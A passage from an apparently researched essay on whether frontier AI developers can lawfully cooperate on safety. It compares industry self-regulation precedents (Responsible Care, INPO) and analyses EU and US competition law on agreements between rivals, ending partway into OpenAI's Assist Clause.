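Hua and Belfield thought cooperation was feasible despite "fierce market rivalry". One reason was that companies were competing partly on safety. Governments, campaigners and the public were demanding responsible AI, which made it an "essential competitive parameter", meaning that companies try to outdo each other on it, as they do on price. A company that fell short could suffer badly, and Hua and Belfield give the example of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook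 users' data.

This pressure works only when outsiders can see the failure. The public could understand the misuse of personal data once journalists had exposed it, but Askell and colleagues argued that customers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system. A company competing for trust might then spend its money on appearing safe. The pressure also does not come from the market alone, since Hua and Belfield's main evidence of demand for responsible AI is the European Commission's proposed law.

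Their other reason was that all companies can gain from cooperation. If companies tell each other about accidents, all of them can avoid repeating the mistakes. Common safety benchmarks can make customers more willing to use any company's AI. Companies were already working together in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body with about 100 members that included the largest Western technology companies. Hua and Belfield accept that this argument does not cover every case. Under the Assist Clause a company might in effect have to shut down, and under the Windfall Clause it would give up large profits. They justify those sacrifices by the extreme risks of advanced AI, which give the public a reason to want them but may not give shareholders a reason to agree. They also say that they did not set out to assess how likely companies were to cooperate.

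### Employees who could leave

AI companies depended on a small number of researchers, who could refuse to do work they thought harmful. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, and that those with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said researchers should "vote with their feet" and that individually they "have a lot of power".

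Google's staff used that power in 2018. After news broke in March that the company was working on Project Maven, a US military AI programme, 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Researchers also put pressure on organisations that did not employ them. Fifty announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The results of protests against technology companies' contracts with US immigration agencies were less clear.

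Belfield gives two reasons for the successes. The researchers had bargaining power because they were hard to replace. They were also what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should aim for. Nuclear scientists and strategists had formed such a community before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers at rival companies went to the same conferences and published on the same websites, so a norm they adopted could spread through the industry.

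Belfield did not apply this argument to a race between developers, but it applies there too. If researchers leave a careless company for a careful one, the careless company loses people it needs to stay ahead. A small British survey he cites found that 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general. However, the protests in his examples were mostly about whom a company worked for or how it treated its staff. None was about slowing down, and employees who own stock may have as much to gain from speed as their employers. Leung also doubted how far researchers could change a company's strategy. An interviewer reminded her that Microsoft had said it would sell AI to the government after Google had said it would not, so the protest at Google mainly changed which company did the work.

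Belfield also gave reasons why employees might lose their influence. Universities were training more specialists, and companies might need fewer researchers and more people to apply existing methods. A larger workforce that had not met at the same small conferences might agree on less. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements not to speak publicly about their work. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some non-academic evidence that large AI companies now do more military work and meet less resistance from staff.

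### What these writers still wanted from government

Leung thought the industry needed government, and so did Askell and colleagues, who count regulation and liability among the incentives that make cooperation rational. Both reduce what a company can gain by defecting.

Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. A company may sincerely prefer to sell a system that nobody can use to persecute people, but the safeguards may cost more than they bring in. If the law requires every company to build them, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so. Governments can also push an industry to regulate itself, which scholars call meta-regulation.

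The common position was that companies could start on governance before governments were ready. Leung ended her talk by saying that companies were not sufficient, because they cannot pass laws and independent organisations are often better at checking whether companies keep their promises. She wanted governance that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable", at least in its early stages. Cihon, Schuett and Baum's 2021 paper on corporate governance similarly argued that governments, workers, investors, rival companies and the media could all influence how a corporation handles AI.

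### The chemical makers' programme

Askell and colleagues mention two industries that tried to regulate themselves and compare the results in a footnote. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), set up by American nuclear utilities, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association required its members to join. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much companies had to cut pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One board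 member said the association relied on gentle persuasion, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions reports that US law requires from factories. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. This effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore found no evidence that the programme improved its members' performance,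 and only weak evidence that it made their performance worse.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in the manuscript of a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by looking at a firm's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole firm to join, but it would not directly clean up the firm's plant in Louisiana. Such pressure can therefore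 help separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to the size of a plant's workforce. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled about a year of progress. Both studies cover the period before 2002, during which the programme had no independent certification.

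### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked when it considered it as a model for oil companies. About every two years a team of some 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks inspecting each nuclear site. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year the chief executives of all 26 utilities met in private to hear everyone's grades, and an executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. The industry's own insurance company also saw the grades and charged the better plants less. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

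INPO showed its strength at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors found pervasive safety problems from 1984 onward, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO kept up the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

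INPO's own figures, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, show large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. About 28 years later the median plant produced over 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. But these figures compare the industry with its own past, not members with non-members as the studies of Responsible Care do. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Even Devanney, a commentator who greatly admires INPO, attributes much of the 1980s rise in output to growing demand for electricity.

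### How much the regulator mattered

Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO may have done better because the NRC could monitor and penalize it. King and Lenox repeat a phrase for the same idea, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Documents from the time describe a looser connection. The agreements between the two bodies were not legally binding, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. NRC staff could not name a case in which an evaluation had led them to pursue a safety problem.

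The NRC did not normally punish utilities for failing INPO's inspections. But it also inspected every plant itself and could close one, as it did Peach Bottom. The threat of closure might have influenced utilities even if the NRC seldom used it. Devanney disagrees, arguing that plants would be just as safe without the NRC because an accident at one would hurt all of INPO's members, which gave them "skin in the game". Nobody can test this, since INPO has never operated without a regulator. INPO and the NRC still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

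King and Lenox note two other differences between the industries. INPO had far fewer members, and regulation limited the economic competition between them. The second difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants an INPO for AI. A nuclear utility that closed a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to another utility, whereas fear of losing ground to a rival drives an AI race.

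INPO's confidentiality also kept some safety information from the public. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities in confidence. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. INPO maintained that utilities would be less frank if outsiders could read its reports. AI developers who inspected each other on the same terms might come to trust each other without anyone else learning what the inspections found.

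### Cheats, outsiders and foreign rivals

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that Responsible Care failed in a predictable way. A scheme that cannot expel or punish anyone attracts companies with something to hide (adverse selection), and its members can reduce their efforts after joining (moral hazard). Companies outside the scheme can also free ride on the better reputation that members' efforts create. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses all three problems and looks for public policies that would improve self-regulation.

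King and Lenox add that the chemical companies were mainly protecting their reputation. Fishermen who agree to catch fewer fish benefit directly from the fish they leave, but a chemical company benefits from lower pollution only if the public notices. A trade association can therefore serve its members by changing what people believe. AI developers may resemble the fishermen if they fear a catastrophe that would hurt them too, and the chemical companies if they mostly fear bad publicity.

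The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing could supplement government but not replace it, and cited two cases where relying on it had failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks had failed to foresee how falling house prices would affect them. In the same year a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of waste. Electric utilities had been managing such ash under their own voluntary plan, and the federal environmental regulator had reduced its involvement.

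The problem is worse across borders. INPO oversaw 66 nuclear sites, all in one country, which could not be moved and needed a licence to operate. AGI projects were spread across dozens of countries, and an agreement among the careful companies might only help the others catch up.

Supporters of cooperation reply that a pact does not need everyone if only a few developers are building the most advanced systems. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common good enough to provide it even while others free ride. Supporters add that a company that moves abroad can still be subject to its former country's rules on what it sells there. Outsiders other than governments can also enforce a scheme. King and Lenox suggest independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups, and INPO's insurer played this role.

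These outsiders would still need information. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries. They also said that the chemical association had little control over its members, partly because antitrust rules often restrict how competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The Deepwater Horizon commission likewise expected oil executives to want assurances that nobody would later use their joint safety work as evidence of an antitrust violation.

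## How competition law judges agreements between rivals

The oil executives had good reason to want assurances, because a worthy purpose does not by itself make an agreement between rivals lawful. European and American courts first ask whether the firms agreed on anything. They condemn a few kinds of agreement almost automatically. For the rest, they compare the harm to competition with the benefits. Safety might help a defendant at this stage, if the law counts it as a benefit.

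### Fourteen proposals and one rule

Hua and Belfield test fourteen kinds of cooperation against EU law and sort them into two groups. The Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause would take effect only once AI was far more advanced. Companies could start the others immediately, from telling each other about accidents to withholding dangerous research. For each of the fourteen, Hua and Belfield look for a design that would keep it outside the prohibition or, failing that, for grounds for an exemption. Hua had represented technology companies such as Google and Nvidia in competition cases, and much of the article is practical advice on lowering legal risk.

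Hua and Belfield's analysis is limited to Article 101, with occasional references to British law. They expect that whatever causes trouble in Europe will probably cause trouble in the United States too. They warn that a plan that satisfies Article 101 may still break EU rules on mergers, state subsidies or the abuse of a dominant position. They wrote two years before the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

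### What Europe treats as an agreement

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between "undertakings" whose "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. An undertaking is anyone who offers goods or services on a market. A developer can be one even if it is a non-profit, and Hua and Belfield think the Partnership on AI would probably count. The prohibition doesn't apply to agreements between companies in the same corporate group, because the law treats them as one undertaking.

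Even an unsigned gentlemen's agreement or simple understanding is covered by the prohibition, as long as at least two firms share an intention to behave in a certain way. The prohibition also covers "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation" for the risks of competing. Firms can break the law as soon as they reach an understanding, even if they never act on it. For example, the heads of two labs could break the law by agreeing over dinner to hold back their next models, even if neither lab then did so.

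A company that decides independently does not break the rules on agreements between rivals, even if it has studied its rivals first. Public statements are harder to classify. In a case that ended in 2016, the Commission objected to container shipping lines regularly announcing future price increases. It took the preliminary view that the announcements let each line signal its intentions to the others, though it did not allege secret contact between them. The lines promised to change their practice and the Commission closed the case, so no court tested the theory.

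The prohibition also applies only if an agreement could affect trade between EU countries and has an appreciable effect on competition. The Commission normally ignores agreements between competitors whose combined market share is 10 percent or less, unless the agreements restrict competition by object. The leading developers' combined share would probably exceed 10 percent, although nobody can measure market shares for a product that does not exist yet.

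### Object, effect and exemption

A restriction by object is so harmful by nature that the Commission does not have to prove its effects. Examples include price fixing, limits on output, and payments to a rival for delaying a product. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, put a plan by Irish beef processors in this category. The industry had too much capacity, and the firms that stayed in business would have paid others to leave. The processors said they were trying to rescue their industry, but the Court ruled that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues a legitimate aim. However, *Revised Horizontal Regime*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Commission now accepts, following the courts, that it must interpret the category strictly.

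For any other agreement, the Commission must show that harm to competition is likely. In 1998 an EU court overturned the Commission's decision on a joint venture to run night trains through the Channel Tunnel, calling the Commission's account of the harm "a hypothesis unsupported by any evidence".

Firms whose agreement does restrict competition can still claim the exemption in Article 101(3). Suppose that several toy makers agree to stop using a cheap paint that may poison children. They would have to meet four conditions:

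1. The agreement must improve products or contribute to technical or economic progress. Safer toys would qualify if the makers could show that the paint does harm.
2. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The added safety must be worth at least as much to the people who buy toys as any rise in price costs them.
3. Every restriction must be indispensable. The agreement would fail if each maker could realistically have changed its paint alone, or if a warning label would have worked as well.
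4. The agreement must not eliminate competition. The makers could satisfy this by continuing to compete on price and design.

The burden of proof is on the firms, who must supply "convincing arguments and evidence" on every point. They must explain how the agreement causes the benefit, how large and likely the benefit is, and when it will arrive. In a 2007 decision against Mastercard, the Commission dismissed "general references to economic theory" unsupported by facts and data.

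The race argument is hard to support under this standard. The models by Armstrong and colleagues, and the later models that followed them, are economic theory, and many of their numbers are assumptions. Hua and Belfield write that competition authorities usually expect a race between companies to produce better products, including safer ones. Developers would need evidence that their own race was having the opposite effect, and some of the best evidence would be internal records showing that they had been careless.

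### What a breach costs in Europe

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with revenue of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €4 billion. Hua and Belfield argue that even a rich company could not just pay the fine and continue the agreement. The Commission can order the company to end the agreement and charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. It once charged Microsoft €1.5 million a day for disobeying an order to share technical information. Investigations can be slow, and the one into Google's search business lasted eight years, but the Commission can order a company to stop before an investigation ends if it fears serious and irreparable damage.

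The agreement is also void, so if one developer in a safety pact broke its promise to test more carefully, the others could not ask a court to enforce it. This would remove one of the penalties that might have made the developers keep their promises.

Being based in California gives a developer little protection from EU competition law. The European Commission can act on an agreement made abroad if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, or if the firms carry it out there. It can also reach a foreign parent company through a European subsidiary. Hua and Belfield doubt that developers could keep an agreement secret for long. A rival that has fallen behind has a strong reason to complain, and may have taken part in the early talks.

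People who lose money because of a breach can sue in national courts, sometimes for far more than any fine. The Commission imposed no fine in its Mastercard decision, but Mastercard later faced a £14 billion British lawsuit on behalf of 46 million consumers, which it settled for £200 million.

### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires an agreement, and American courts will not infer one merely because rivals behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons for staying out.

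Executives can still face legal risk without agreeing on a price or a date. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has told courts that sharing information can violate Section 1 without proof of an agreement to fix prices. In the Department's view, even sharing aggregated figures that do not identify individual competitors can be a violation.

The subscribers who sued four developers in 2026 rely heavily on public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they allege most of the coordination took place on 12 September. On that day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the leaders of the three other companies publicly agreed with him. The subscribers accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. Under *Twombly*, they must therefore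 point to facts suggesting that the executives did more than announce similar opinions.

Once a US court finds that there is an agreement, it chooses a standard for judging it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually per se illegal, which means the court will not consider the reasons for them. European law is less strict, because even a restriction by object can in theory qualify for an exemption, though it rarely does.

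Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. In Europe, firms that want an exemption must themselves prove that every restriction was indispensable. For agreements that look obviously harmful, courts sometimes use a shortened version of the rule of reason known as a "quick look".

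The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason can decide a case, but the line between them is not fixed. Felstead explains that courts may decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience of, or where the product could not exist without some cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), an American college association had limited how many football games its members could televise. Such limits on output would normally be per se illegal, but colleges have to agree on some things, such as the rules of play, to have any games to sell. The Supreme Court therefore used the rule of reason, though the association still lost. A developer could argue that courts have no experience of AI safety agreements, but it could hardly argue that no AI product would exist without one.

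The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. An individual convicted under Section 1 can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. The 2026 plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and say that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable. If a court agreed and put a subscriber's loss at $100, the companies would owe that subscriber $300.

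A sympathetic federal government cannot fully protect AI companies that cooperate, because many others can sue them. When Semafor asked the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about such cooperation in April 2026, he said he was open to "creative solutions" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*). But as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, state attorneys general do not have to follow federal policy, and neither do private plaintiffs.

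### Engineers who said that competition was dangerous

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and discuss the fee afterwards. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hurried work, which would endanger the public. Askell and colleagues later made essentially the same argument about AI developers competing over release dates.

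The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that a judge applying the rule of reason could not decide otherwise for one profession. The Court acknowledged that engineers' work affects public safety, but said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. It said an industry that considered itself unsuited to competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

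Felstead suggests that a court might view AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not the developers' customers. The second reason is weak, because most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer either, and the Court knew that when it ruled. The scale of the danger is a better argument, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on scale.

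The decision left more room for rules that promote competition. The Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules may sometimes do this, and that such rules could survive the rule of reason. The Society's rule had instead stopped clients from comparing prices, and the Society defended it by saying that competition itself was the danger. If AI customers cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones, a common safety test might help them compare products, and developers could defend it as good for competition. They would have much more trouble defending a promise to compete less on the grounds that racing is dangerous, even if the promise did more for safety.

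### Carmakers who agreed to clean less

Two cases about car exhaust help explain why competition authorities distrust rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's four main carmakers and their trade association over equipment to reduce smog. Since the 1950s the companies had shared their patents and research on the problem, which resembles the joint safety research that Askell and colleagues recommended. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they all accepted. Under such an agreement, no company had to worry that a rival would produce a cleaner car first and show regulators that it was possible.

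The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to let others use the patents involved without paying royalties, and not to conspire to hold back pollution controls. Because they settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether a public benefit could have justified the arrangement.

The European case ended in July 2021, a few months after Hua and Belfield's article appeared. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. More fluid can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and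 had assured each other that they would not compete to do so.

The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It did not object to other parts of the companies' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

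In both cases the authorities accused firms of agreeing to do less for the public, whereas under the AI proposals firms would agree to do more. But an agreed minimum can easily become a maximum. If developers agreed on a common set of safety tests and privately assured each other that nobody would go further, they would be doing what the German carmakers did. A regulator looking only at the tests might not be able to tell whether the developers had given such assurances.

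Rivals who cooperate for a sincere purpose can still end up breaking competition law. Hua and Belfield cite a group of detergent makers who worked together to make washing powder less harmful to the environment and ended up coordinating prices. In 2011 the Commission fined two of them, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, a total of €315 million.

### Washing machines and windscreens

Firms have sometimes won approval for agreements that made products better. In the 1990s most of Europe's washing-machine makers agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making or importing the machines that used the most electricity. These were about a tenth of the machines sold and included some of the cheapest. The companies had over 90 percent of the market, and the European Commission found that removing these machines from sale restricted competition, but it approved the agreement.

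The Commission nevertheless granted an exemption in a decision published in 2000. A buyer would pay more for the machine but recover the difference through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months, depending on use and electricity prices. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The makers could still compete on price, brand and other features.

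CECED is the most encouraging precedent for developers who want to keep dangerous systems off the market, because the Commission allowed almost an entire industry to agree to withdraw its least efficient washing machines. But the machines already had official efficiency ratings, and anyone could calculate the savings from an electricity bill. Those savings alone repaid buyers for the higher purchase price, even without counting the environmental benefit. AI developers have no comparably simple way to measure what buyers would gain from the withdrawal of a dangerous system.

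In *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* (1994), the Commission counted safety itself as a benefit. Two glass makers wanted to develop a new kind of car glass through a joint venture. The Commission saw risks to competition but granted an exemption. The new glass would make driving safer and, because it was lighter, save fuel. Working together would also cut the cost of research and bring the glass to market sooner. The decision is compatible with the one on engineers because the glass makers argued that they would give drivers a safer product sooner, not that competition was dangerous. A safety agreement that delays a product could claim the safety benefit but not the earlier release.

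### A route for professional rules

A few agreements have fallen outside Article 101(1) and so needed no exemption. The Dutch bar association prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, which restricted the services both could offer. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld the rule because the association could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. Lawyers have to be independent and keep their clients' secrets, while accountants may have to disclose what they find.

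*Wouters* might help AI developers, because a court that followed it could consider an agreement's public purpose directly, without first asking whether customers gained financially. Hua and Belfield mention the case only in a footnote, and observe that the Dutch rule had a "public law character". No law has given a group of AI developers the kind of regulatory power that Dutch law gave the bar association over lawyers.

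The Court of Justice narrowed the *Wouters* exception further in December 2023, in a case about football clubs that wanted to form a European Super League. It held that the exception does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object. A code of good practice might still qualify, but an agreement to limit output probably would not.

### Europe's new guidelines on sustainability

The EU's 2001 guidance had a separate chapter on environmental agreements, which the next revision dropped. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which took effect that July, brought the subject back in a chapter on "sustainability agreements" and also revised the advice on exchanging information. The chapter defines sustainability broadly, to include economic, environmental and social development. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability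 rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* notes that this covers labour and human rights.

An agreement with a sustainable purpose must still pass the usual test. The chapter mainly explains how the Commission will apply it, beginning with agreements that raise no concern because they do not affect competition. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* lists several examples. Companies may run a joint awareness campaign, or build a shared database of suppliers with good or bad practices, as long as nobody has to buy from particular suppliers. The Commission also sees no problem with agreements that only ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding international treaty.

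For common standards, such as a shared label or a promise to phase out a harmful material, the Commission created what lawyers call a soft safe harbour. It considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all these conditions:

- Any interested competitor can take part in developing the standard, through an open process.
- Nobody outside the agreement has to follow it.
- Participants remain free to go beyond it.
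- They exchange no more sensitive information than the standard requires.
- Everyone can use the standard on fair terms.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or else the participants have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

The German carmakers would have failed the third condition. The harbour is "soft" partly because, if a standard fails a condition, the Commission examines it in the ordinary way rather than treating it as automatically illegal.

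Firms also gained some protection against automatic condemnation. *Sustainability Agreements in the EU* (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, 2023) argues that the Commission would judge most or all genuine sustainability agreements by their effects, which would leave room for an exemption. Other lawyers were less positive. A column published by PYMNTS (2023) said that the guidelines sent "mixed signals" and that some companies felt discouraged from cooperating at all. Colangelo (2024) concluded that the Commission had "cautiously confirmed its traditional stance", while allowing for broader kinds of benefit.

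### Whose benefits count

The main disagreement is about benefits to people who do not buy the product. *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (Czapracka, Harjula and Kuhn, 2023) describes three kinds of benefit that the Commission now recognises. A buyer may get a better product, such as food that tastes better because it is organic. A buyer may also value the product's effect on others, and so be willing to pay more for coffee if the growers receive a decent wage. The third kind is a collective benefit, which reaches a wider group whether or not its members value it.

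The Commission counts collective benefits only if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so their share of the benefit counts. European shoppers who pay more for cotton grown with fewer chemicals probably do not live near the cotton fields, so the benefit there does not count. Crowell & Moring's *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2023) warns that firms may struggle to justify a restrictive agreement whose benefits do not go directly to their customers. The Dutch competition authority had been more willing to look beyond those customers, according to De Brauw (2022), a Dutch law firm commenting on the draft.

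Suppose an agreement between AI developers delays a better system, which costs each of a million subscribers €20. The delay prevents €100 million of damage that would have been spread evenly over 50 million people, including the subscribers. Society gains €80 million overall, but each subscriber loses €20 and gains only €2. The agreement would fail the second condition of Article 101(3), because the subscribers' share of the benefit does not make up for their loss.

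The result could change if the danger were a catastrophe. Suppose the same delay reduced everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one in 100,000. If the authorities valued a life at €3 million, this would be worth €30 to each subscriber, more than the €20 they lost. The customers would be among the people protected, so the overlap that the Commission requires would exist. But the developers would have to prove the one-in-100,000 reduction, and none could do that with the kind of data the Commission demanded from Mastercard.

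### Could AI safety count as sustainability?

The guidelines do not mention AI safety. Their list of sustainability goals includes fighting climate change, upholding human rights and making infrastructure resilient, but the Commission presents these only as examples. Developers could plausibly describe protection against large accidents, or against biased decisions about loans and prison sentences, as social development. Even if that description did not fit, they could rely on the guidelines' reasoning, since the Commission says it is applying the ordinary competition rules.

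As part of that reasoning, the Commission accepts that a company acting alone may suffer a "first mover disadvantage", because it pays for a more sustainable product while its rivals free ride on its efforts. Cooperation can then achieve what no company would have done by itself. This closely resembles the race argument, since a developer that tests more carefully than its rivals faces a similar disadvantage, though it mainly loses time.

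The Commission also says in its guidelines that companies do not need an agreement to reach a goal that the law already obliges each of them to reach, although cooperation may still be indispensable for reaching it more cheaply. The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers who agreed to do only that would struggle to show that their agreement was indispensable. They would have a better case for precautions that the Act does not require, but they would have no official standard to show that those precautions were worth the cost.

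The guidelines also bind only the Commission. National courts can take them into account but do not have to follow them, so a developer that relied on them could still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

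## Promises to stop competing or to share profits

Hua and Belfield found serious legal risks in the Assist Clause, which commits a developer to stop competing, if rivals adopt it together. They found little risk in the Windfall Clause, which commits a developer to share some of its profits. The main reason for the difference is that the Assist Clause reduces competition directly, which is also how it is supposed to make AI safer.

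### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but said the promise might typically take effect when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Suppose a rival thinks it has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, while OpenAI puts the figure at 40 percent. OpenAI could keep competing, because the Charter names nobody to settle the disagreement and so leaves the decision to the company that would have to step aside. The Charter also doesn't define "value-aligned" or specify how much help OpenAI would give or what would happen if OpenAI's own chances were just as good. By stepping aside, OpenAI would give up a position it considered essential, since it wrote elsewhere in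 the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the Assist Clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the five principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026 do not include the clause. The closest they come is a statement that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. In such a period OpenAI would wait with its rivals and then continue, whereas under the Assist Clause it would stop competing.

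Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. OpenAI has been less clear. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, the same month that OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as guiding its work. The new principles also fit badly with the old promise. According to Euronews, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody had the ring, whereas the Assist Clause committed OpenAI to helping a single project get it. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in September 2026, when it announced that the three were working together on safety, as reported by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

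### Making the promise

Hua and Belfield analyse the Assist Clause in two steps, because companies can break Article 101 when they make the promise and again when they carry it out.

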